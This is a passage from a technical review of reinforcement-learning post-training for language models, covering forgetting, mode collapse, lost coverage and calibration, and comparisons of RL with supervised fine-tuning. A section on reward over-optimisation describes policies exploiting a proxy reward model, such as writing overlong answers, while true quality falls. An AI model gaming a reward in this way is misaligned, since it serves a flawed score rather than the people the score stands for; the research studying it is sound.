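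The order of training also matters. When Cai and colleagues trained a Qwen model on chat and then maths, its chat performance dropped sharply, but training on maths and then chat did less damage to maths. The inner product of the two gradients can't by itself explain this difference, because it is the same whichever comes first. However, the two orders take the model through different weights, and the updates for chat and maths can differ in size.

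### Damage without a gradient conflict

Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on code, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its maths score was 66.5 after the maths stage and 57.7 at the end. Since maths and question answering had a cosine near zero, the researchers looked beyond the first-order formula. If later training moves the weights by $\delta$, the loss on maths (lower is better) changes by

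$$
\Delta L = g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top \bar{H}\, \delta
$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the maths loss just after the maths stage, and $\bar{H}$ measures how sharply that loss curves along the way. The first term is the effect that the inner product captures. When maths training has converged, $g$ is close to zero and so is that term. The second can still be large. At the bottom of a valley the ground is level, but a long enough walk in either direction leads uphill.

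The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Just after the maths stage, the loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as sharply in a direction the team had linked to the damage as in random directions, but at the end of the question-answering stage the curvature in that direction was negative. The near-zero cosine came from training on the tasks together, while the damage occurred when the model was trained on them one after another. The effect of even a slightly negative cosine could also add up over hundreds of updates.

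### Where the weights change

Reinforcement learning leaves most weights almost unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined seven algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, on ten models. They found that training changed only 5% to 30% of the weights, but that these changes were spread across nearly every weight matrix.

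Two tasks can depend on the same part of a network even if training changes different parts for each. Ding and colleagues trained a separate model on each task and listed the 10% of neurons in each layer that had changed most. The lists for any two tasks shared less than a fifth of their neurons. When they listed the most active neurons instead, the lists for maths and question answering shared just over half. Creative writing shared fewer active neurons with the other tasks, and the creative-writing stage damaged maths less than the question-answering stage did.

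The team then tested whether these neurons were responsible. They picked neurons that were active in both tasks and that question-answering training had changed a lot, against the direction of maths training. Undoing the changes to these neurons, 1.3% of the network, recovered 20% of the maths accuracy lost in that stage. Undoing the changes to a random 1.3% recovered nothing. Undoing the changes to a larger 9.8%, which included attention weights, recovered 57% and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation, but they come from single training runs and leave much of the loss unexplained.

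A larger network may have more capacity to keep tasks separate. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment that added a rare task to ordinary language-model training. In a 20-million-parameter model, gradients from ordinary text often conflicted with the task's gradient. In a 1-billion-parameter model, they were almost perpendicular to it. The experiment did not involve reinforcement learning, though. On the tests where InstructGPT models clearly got worse, the largest model lost the most points, so size alone is not a reliable protection.

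Measurements of a model's internal activity can also miss a loss of ability. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models on preference data and tested how well a simple classifier could distinguish preferred from rejected answers using that activity. The classifier did about as well after PPO as before, and better after GRPO. Yet PPO lowered one model's coding score from 4.75 to 3.75 out of 10, while its average over all categories rose slightly. Another model's coding score rose. These scores are noisy because each category has few questions, but the classifier tests a distinction that the training rewards, so it would not necessarily detect damage to anything else.

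### When the score is wrong on unfamiliar answers

Reward over-optimisation can make a policy worse even on the prompts it is trained on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how over-optimisation develops.

Measuring it with people would have required a huge number of judgements, so the team instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, and trained a policy with PPO to raise a proxy's score. For most runs they set the KL penalty to zero.

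At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, this curve fitted the gold score:

$$
R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)
$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the early gains, and $\beta$ sets how quickly they fade. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, it peaks at 1.8, when the KL divergence is about 20, and returns to zero when the divergence is about 148. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. If $\beta$ were 0.3 and $\alpha$ were still 1, the peak would be 3.1, at a divergence of about 106.

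Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Suppose that longer answers were always better in that data. The proxy would learn to favour length, and the policy would then write answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where writing more no longer helps. Random errors in the proxy's scores would also waste some of the optimisation, but under the team's simple assumptions they would slow the gains without reversing them.

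Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the policy stop sooner, much as in the toy example, though the team warned that this result might depend on their settings. Stopping sooner still helps if the policy would otherwise go past the peak gold score. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

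The experiment's main weakness is its gold model. It does not capture the gap between human judgements and what people really want, and because it is the same kind of network as the proxies, it may share errors with them that the comparison hides.

Later work has extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. The judge there was GPT-4. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data:

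$$
\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}
$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Up to a point, moving farther from the reference model brings more gain, as in the earlier work. After that, the amount of data sets the limit, which rises very slowly as comparisons are added. Doubling their number justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence. The predicted dependence on $M$ fitted the results well in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, although plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy.

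These tests picked or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than picking the best of many samples, so developers can't assume the new limit applies to PPO.

Over-optimisation and forgetting can look alike in a finished model, but they need different tests and fixes. Tests on other tasks can reveal forgetting, but finding over-optimisation requires a judge more reliable than the reward model to assess the policy's answers to the training prompts. Retraining the reward model on human comparisons of the policy's latest answers can correct a misleading score, but it won't keep the model from forgetting French if none of the prompts involve French. Mixing French text into training could prevent that, though the reward model would still overrate long answers.

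## Why does the range of answers narrow?

A model's range of answers can narrow even on prompts in its training set, and even when the reward is accurate. A model that suggested eight different cat names in ten attempts before reinforcement learning might suggest Luna nine times afterward. This narrowing comes partly from the training objective, but more from how answers are sampled during training.

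### Small differences in reward

Since the optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, the odds between two answers to the same prompt are:

$$
\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\; e^{\,(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}
$$

Suppose the reference model writes each of two answers half the time, and their rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.02$ the exponent is 5, so the optimal policy favors the higher-scoring answer by 148 to 1 and writes it 99.3% of the time. Yet under the formula used to train reward models, a gap of 0.1 means that people would choose that answer only 52.5% of the time.

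*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that lost diversity is often a natural result of solving the training problem correctly. It argues that under common settings the optimal distribution has only one mode, or group of likely answers. With the penalty weight at $\beta = 0.001$, the value used to train DeepSeek-R1, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers that were equally likely before training makes one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) had already pointed out that with no penalty, maximising reward turns the model into a degenerate distribution, which puts all the probability on one answer.

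*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the optimal policy cannot collapse completely, because every answer the reference model could write keeps some probability. This is correct, but that probability can be one in $10^{43}$, which is too small for the answer to ever be sampled in practice.

Raising $\beta$ shifts probability from answers with higher rewards to answers that were already likely under the reference model, so it does not always increase variety. In one example from GX-Chen and colleagues, a likely answer earns a reward of 0.75 and a less likely one earns 1. The optimal policy gives the likely answer more often when $\beta$ is above about 0.13 and the other more often when $\beta$ is below that. It gives both often only when $\beta$ is near that value.

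### When every correct answer earns the same

An automatic checker usually gives all correct answers the same reward. The exponent is then zero, and the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model solves a problem by algebra 15 times as often as by geometry, so does the optimal policy. This imbalance comes from the reference model, but GX-Chen and colleagues count it as a failure because the geometric solution stays rare even though it earns the same reward.

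With such a reward, the optimum also moves probability from wrong answers to right ones. This would raise the chance of solving a training problem within k attempts (pass@k) for every k. If pass@k falls on training problems, the exact optimum cannot be the reason.

In real training runs, the range of answers narrows further than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually "1", which it had favoured before training. At the optimum, the model should still write both numbers, unless it almost never wrote "2" before training.

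Training can widen the gap in probability between equally good answers. Suppose a policy writes correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 20% and a wrong answer 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. But A appears three times as often, so it is reinforced three times as much. If the policy has one adjustable number per answer, a single averaged update with a learning rate of 1 raises the odds of A over B from 3 to about 3.25. The odds keep rising until the wrong answer has disappeared. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the narrowing to maximising expected reward, rather than just to weak exploration or weak regularisation.

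*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds another cause, which is that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Suppose the reference model is right half the time, and the network can learn only two policies. One keeps all the correct answers in their original proportions but makes a mistake 1% of the time. The other always gives the same correct answer, which the reference model gives 5% of the time. Their KL divergences from the reference model are about 0.64 and 3.0. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.04$, the varied policy scores higher, at 0.96 to 0.88. With $\beta = 0.001$, the repetitive one scores higher, at 0.997 to 0.989. When the penalty is weak, a small gain in accuracy can outweigh a large loss of variety.

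Researchers disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence causes the narrowing. The usual "reverse" version averages over the policy's own answers, and the "forward" version averages over those of the distribution the policy is compared with. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes narrowing to the reverse version, which textbooks describe as settling on one mode, and proposes an approximate forward version. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook rule applies to models too simple to match their target, and that a forward penalty, like a reverse one, leaves equally rewarded answers in their original ratio. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also criticizes both penalties, and a third that combines them. These arguments don't rule out the method in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, because it changes how the policy approaches its target rather than which penalty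 defines the target. They do suggest that the method can't restore variety that the target lacks.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Among answers above a quality threshold, they add just enough reward to the rarer ones that a fully optimized model would give all of them equally often. With this change, the model wrote "1" and "2" about equally often in many runs. The problem was much milder in their test on open-ended chat prompts. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer before training and 3.96 after ordinary GRPO, a difference well within the margin of error. With the adjusted reward, it gave 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the penalty.

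### Variety after training on human preferences

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early controlled measurement in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by PPO against a reward model. They then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries of the same post differed.

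After PPO, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and, as measured by a network that compares sentences, in meaning. They contradicted each other about as often as before. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. The team found no meaningful differences in diversity between models trained to follow general instructions, but suspected that its measures did not suit longer answers.

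The PPO model was better at the task itself. GPT-4, used in place of human judges, more often chose its summaries over the SFT model's, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were not part of the training. Among the instruction-following models, the one trained with PPO also did better on unfamiliar prompts with several steps.

Kirk and colleagues then tried a stronger KL penalty, expecting more variety and somewhat lower quality, but both fell. At the optimum, a stronger penalty would have brought the policy closer to the more varied SFT model, so this result is another sign that real runs can end far from the optimum.

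### Does the policy solve fewer problems?

Narrowing on maths and code matters most if it removes the only correct solutions a model could find. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem.

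The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Results were similar for code and for maths problems with images. In the team's own training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

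Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, since wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, they could judge six rarely solved problems and found at least one valid solution for five of them. Coding problems provide a further check, because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

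Yue and colleagues also tried some simple fixes. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less likely words more common, made the trained model as random as the base model but closed little of the gap. Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 during training helped slightly. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse.

Training can miss the rare solutions that matter at large $k$. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, it has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. But a training group of 8 answers contains a correct one only 1.6% of the time. In all the other groups every reward is zero, so they do nothing to offset updates from other problems that make the rare solution less likely.

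Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR methods mostly help a model find solutions it could already produce. *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model solves. Its method periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy and resets the optimiser. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard RLVR gets no signal from problems the model never solves, but argues that a suitable sequence of problems can help the model solve more of them.

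Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found both outcomes. They trained small models with GRPO and no KL penalty on four kinds of problem, including Knights and Knaves (puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth) and cryptarithms (sums in which letters replace the digits). The table also shows runs with replay, in which the policy keeps training on its own earlier successes.

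| Task and model | Pass@1: before | GRPO | GRPO + replay | Pass@64: before | GRPO | GRPO + replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5 | 93.4 | 96.6 | 76.4 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Cryptarithms, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.4 | 31.8 | 58.6 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.5 | 23.1 | 25.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 62.7 |
| Maths, Llama3.2-3B | 12.3 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
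| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 23.7 | 34.4 | 41.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Code, Qwen3-1.7B | 32.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.4 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 85.8 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Code, Llama3.2-3B | 23.8 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 77.9 |

GRPO increased the share of problems solved within 64 attempts on both kinds of puzzle and reduced it in all six maths and code settings. The gain on Knights and Knaves may be larger than it looks. The test puzzles have three to seven islanders, so each has between 8 and 128 possible answers, and random guessing would solve about 78% of them within 64 attempts. The untrained model solved 76.4%, which is not evidence that it could reach those answers by reasoning.

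This suggests that coverage grows when the starting model can barely do a task and shrinks when the model already produces many rare solutions that training can remove. That is still a guess, because only two kinds of puzzle were tested, both on one model. A base model might also catch up on the puzzles if it had far more than 64 attempts.

### Solutions found and then lost

A policy can lose solutions even when its training problems never change. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the policy's own progress, which changes what it learns from. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so as the policy improves, the problems that drive learning change, as do the answers it samples. The team calls the resulting losses endogenous forgetting because they come from training itself rather than from a switch to a new task.

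An average score can hide these losses, so they tracked each problem separately. Let $m(q,t)$ be the success rate on problem $q$ at checkpoint $t$, and $m^\star(q,t)$ the best rate so far. Then

$$
\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[m(q,t) - m(q,0)]}_{\text{net gain}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[m^\star(q,t) - m(q,0)]}_{\text{attained gain}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[m^\star(q,t) - m(q,t)]}_{\text{unrecovered loss}}
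$$

If success on one problem rises from 20% to 90% and then falls to 60%, the attained gain is 70 points, the unrecovered loss is 30 and the net gain is 40. The best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, which exaggerates the loss. To correct for this, the team also picked the best checkpoint using half of the sampled answers and measured its success rate on the other half.

To isolate the effect of order, the researchers saved the answers that had a positive advantage during GRPO. They then trained two fresh copies of the starting model to imitate these answers in one pass. They trained one copy on the answers in the order the GRPO run had produced them, and the other on the same answers in shuffled order.

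On maths with Qwen2.5-3B, the model trained in order reached a pass@64 of 51.9%, compared with 59.4% for the one trained in shuffled order. Its unrecovered loss was 7.9 points, compared with 3.6. Its attained gain during training was higher, at 15.6 points compared with 14.0, but it finished with a lower pass@1, at 23.2% compared with 26.0%.

Ordered training produced more unrecovered loss than shuffled training in all six combinations of task and model, and a lower pass@64 in five. The exception was on Knights and Knaves, where the ordered model scored 79.6% and the shuffled one 79.2%. The team then repeated the experiment, keeping successes from groups in which every answer was right. This time the ordered model scored lower on Knights and Knaves too, with 81.0% against 83.3%. The losses elsewhere remained, so they do not arise only because mastered problems drop out of training.

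Both copies learned by imitation, so the order of the data can cause forgetting without any reinforcement learning updates. The experiment can't show how much of the forgetting in a full GRPO run comes from order, because GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, and the model's current mistakes affect the data it trains on later.

A live run can't shuffle answers it hasn't produced yet, but it can store old ones. In the replay runs, each update also raised the probability of some earlier correct answers, with a weight of 0.1. These runs replayed problems more often if the policy had recently done badly on them, with a waiting period to keep the same problems from repeating constantly.

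Replay raised pass@64 in all eight settings and reduced unrecovered loss in seven. On maths with Qwen3-8B, the loss fell from 17.5 points to 4.5. The eighth setting was cryptarithms, where the model trained with plain GRPO had little to forget because it stopped improving within about 150 steps. By then it gave both right and wrong answers to hardly any of the training problems, so there was almost no training signal left. With replay, the model could still solve some of those problems some of the time, and pass@1 ended at 58.6% instead of 31.8%.

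Replay also let the policy train at higher learning rates that made plain GRPO collapse. A KL penalty didn't reliably prevent those collapses. On code, a stronger penalty preserved most of the starting model's coverage but sharply limited what the policy learned.

Even with replay, pass@64 on maths and code ended 0.9 to 2.9 points below the starting model's. Replay can only preserve solutions that the policy has sampled during training, so it can't protect the rarest ones. The team tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may forget less.

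### Repeated answers and lost calibration

People sometimes estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and treating disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) shows how narrowing can make this method unreliable. Liu had models answer questions from TruthfulQA ten times each and counted how often all ten answers were essentially the same. For Qwen3-14B, this happened on 1.0% of questions before post-training and 28.5% after.

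When a model's answers to a question all agree, their agreement can't show whether they are right. The model's probabilities for individual words still helped somewhat. On such questions, a wrong answer was less certain than a right one by this measure about 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. On school maths problems, the figure was 72%.

Liu's results don't show that PPO causes the repetition. In one family of models with a checkpoint after each training stage, the share of questions with ten matching answers rose from 0% at the start to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference data without a reward model. The share was only 0.5% for Tulu 3, which also went through RLVR. The result also depends on how answers are compared. In Liu's largest test, 40% of questions got a single answer when answers were grouped by shared word pairs, but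 79% did when a network compared their meanings.

Rewarding accuracy can damage calibration. Suppose a model's well-calibrated belief is that there is a 60% chance a bridge opened in 1912 and a 40% chance it opened in 1913. On questions like this, the model will be right 52% of the time if it samples its answer from these probabilities, and 60% of the time if it always gives the more likely answer. The second policy earns more reward, but the model now gives 100% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, even though it has learned nothing new about bridges.

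OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training weakened the match. Liu cites an analysis in which RLVR made models less certain of individual words but made their final answers more uniform. Varied reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is still considering several answers. Uniform answers aren't necessarily miscalibrated, though, since the model may also be right more often.

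### Which evaluations gain and which lose

Narrowing usually helps when a person reads only one answer. A chatbot that reliably gives its best explanation is more useful than one that sometimes gives its fourth best, and it scores higher on tests that grade a single attempt.

A narrower range of answers does harm when someone can use many attempts. A programmer with a good set of tests can sample 64 programs and keep one that passes, so a fall in pass@64 means fewer solved problems. A student who can't check the answers gains much less from one correct solution in 64 attempts. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice for writing stories or searching for prompts that make a model misbehave, since both need variety. Further reinforcement learning also needs variety, because it can only reinforce answers that the policy still samples.

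Predicting what people will do tests a model differently, because people don't all choose the best or most acceptable option. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money. For each decision, they checked the probabilities a model gave to options such as "accept" and "reject" against what the person did. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. When both models received identical prompts, the base model also predicted better about five times as often as the post-trained one.

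The result reversed for simpler decisions. Post-trained models won by about four to one at predicting choices in single-round games, and by two to one at predicting choices between lotteries. They also predicted the first round of longer games better, when players had no history to react to. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves predictions towards what people approve of, which works until players start to retaliate or return favours.

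Narrowing may contribute to this, but the study's results can't separate it from a change in which choices the model assigns high probability. The study measured the correlation between predicted probabilities and actual decisions, which would stay the same if every probability moved closer to 50% by the same proportion. Most of the post-trained models had gone through both SFT and preference training, so the losses can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

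## Does reinforcement learning forget more or less than supervised fine-tuning?

Researchers compare forgetting under supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning by training copies of one model on the same new task, some with each method, and testing all the copies on other tasks. In most of these comparisons, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, often much less. But two papers from the second half of 2026 report severe forgetting under reinforcement learning too, and researchers still disagree about why it usually causes less.

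### Maths, chemistry and tool use

Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal of MIT published one such comparison, *RL's Razor*, in September 2025. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and requests that required calling software tools. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. For SFT, they used the same prompts with example answers, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote for maths and GPT-4o wrote for chemistry.

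They measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and common sense. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

Comparing a single run of each method can mislead, because a model that learns little also forgets little. The team therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the highest old-task score each method could keep at a given level of new-task performance. As new-task performance improved, old-task scores stayed almost flat with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply in maths, where even small gains came with large losses. SFT on chemistry also improved new-task performance at the expense of old tasks in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

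For the language models, the team tried largely overlapping learning rates for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so reinforcement learning didn't do better just by taking smaller steps. But the SFT answers came from other models, so SFT also trained the model to write like them.

### A toy with handwritten digits

Language models cost too much to train hundreds of times, so the team built a small version of the problem. A small network takes a picture and outputs one of ten labels. For a handwritten digit, any label of the same parity is correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a 6. For a picture of clothing, only the label for that type of garment is correct. The team trained the network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

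Reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Both can reach a perfect score, but they require different amounts of change. Let $p$ be the network's starting distribution over labels for a picture, $S$ the set of correct labels, and $q$ any distribution that is always correct. Then

$$
\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot|S)\big) - \log p(S)
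$$

where $p(\cdot|S)$ is the starting distribution with the wrong labels removed and the rest scaled up. Suppose the network, shown a 6, gives each even label 16% of the time and each odd label 4%. The last term is then $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22, which is the unavoidable cost of always being right. A network that spreads its answers evenly over the five even labels pays nothing more. One that always answers 0 pays another $\log 5$, or 1.61, for a total of 1.83.

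The team made about 500 measurements per method, including checkpoints partway through training. Forgetting followed the same curve for every method when plotted against the KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digit pictures. A quadratic fit to this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), while measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the fit to KL divergence had an $R^2$ of 0.71. The team calls this relationship an empirical forgetting law.

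To go beyond correlation, they also calculated, for each digit picture, the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the least KL divergence, and trained the network to imitate them. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning did. Ordinary SFT on answers from a network trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. So how much a model forgets through imitation depends heavily on which answers it imitates.

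*RL's Razor* attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to its on-policy training. The policy samples answers it is already likely to give, and with a reward of 0 or 1 the update moves it towards the correct ones. That target is $p(\cdot|S)$, the closest distribution that is always right. SFT instead moves the policy towards whatever answers the data contain, however far away they are. The paper proves that repeated policy-gradient updates lead to the closest optimal policy, but under assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy. Real runs can end up farther away than necessary. For example, when GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a model equally for writing "1" or "2", it usually settled on just one of them.

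### Which part of reinforcement learning helps?

In October 2025, Chen and colleagues reported the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on a maths benchmark and two safety datasets. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss is a small improvement.

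| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

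The team then removed parts of GRPO to see which one limited forgetting. Without its KL penalty, GRPO did about as well in every case except Llama models on IFEval. REINFORCE, an older algorithm with no advantage estimate, learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little in most cases. That left on-policy data as the main explanation for the low forgetting.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on seven question-answering datasets in a row. With SFT, its accuracy on the science dataset fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end of the sequence. On MMMU, a general test outside the training data, SFT lowered its score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while reinforcement learning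 raised it to 54.2%. SFT used ten times the learning rate, so its larger updates may explain part of the difference.

Lai and colleagues also found that neither the KL penalty nor written-out reasoning was the main cause of the advantage. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they attribute it to selective updates. If all eight of a model's answers to a question are wrong, GRPO gets no learning signal from that question. SFT still pushes the model towards the example answer, most strongly when the model gives that answer a low probability.

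*RL's Razor* describes their explanation differently, as learning from negative examples, and tests this on the chemistry task. A version of reinforcement learning that learned only from correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, which contrasts right and wrong answers from a fixed dataset, behaved much like SFT. Negative examples therefore don't explain the advantage. But the test doesn't rule out selective updates, because a policy that learns only from its own correct answers also learns nothing from questions it never gets right.

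An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives more direct evidence about selective updates. In their Self-SFT method, the starting model answers the training questions and is then fine-tuned only on its correct answers. It gets no training on questions it failed, and it doesn't have to copy anyone else's style. Yet a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 when trained with GRPO. Skipping questions that are too hard for the starting model is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting.

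This result also fits poorly with the theory in *RL's Razor*. A model's own correct answers are samples from $p(\cdot|S)$, so a model that learned that distribution should have stayed close to the original model. But the measured KL divergence was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. This may be because the model trained twice on at most five fixed answers per question and learned those answers rather than the distribution they came from.

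Training on fresh answers seems to reduce forgetting. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data, SFT was at least as accurate as ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than sampling at every step, as reinforcement learning does. Lowering the learning rate worked less well. At a tenth of the usual rate, Self-SFT forgot less but never reached the same performance on the new task, even after ten passes.

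To explain why on-policy data helps, the team simulated a policy as a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The reinforcement learning objective moved the new hump to its target and left the old one nearly intact. The SFT objective took probability from the old hump, reducing its overlap with the original knowledge by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only one hump, reinforcement learning lost more overlap than SFT (0.70 versus 0.64). Even with two humps, reinforcement learning began to forget when the team moved the target farther away. If language models behave similarly, tests on tasks close to what a model already does will understate how much reinforcement learning can make it forget.

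Mukherjee and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning changes few weights, which was another possible explanation. *RL's Razor* attributes this sparsity, in its own experiments, to training with 16-bit numbers, which are too imprecise to record very small updates. With 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines a network's circuits, the groups of components that work together on a task. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of these circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but it learned the new task more slowly.

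### Forgetting on less familiar tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests were too easy. Lai and colleagues used datasets two to seven years older than the model, whose pretraining data may have included similar material. Another study used only a single jigsaw task.

Their own benchmark, MRCL, has five tasks released between May and October 2025: medical images, finding a route through a grid, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. The team chose recent tasks where the model did poorly at first and gave the correct answers low probability. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images and text, on the five tasks in the order listed.

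The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. CPO is the paper's own method.

| Method | Average accuracy just after training on each task | Average accuracy after all five | Route-finding: just after training | Route-finding: at the end |
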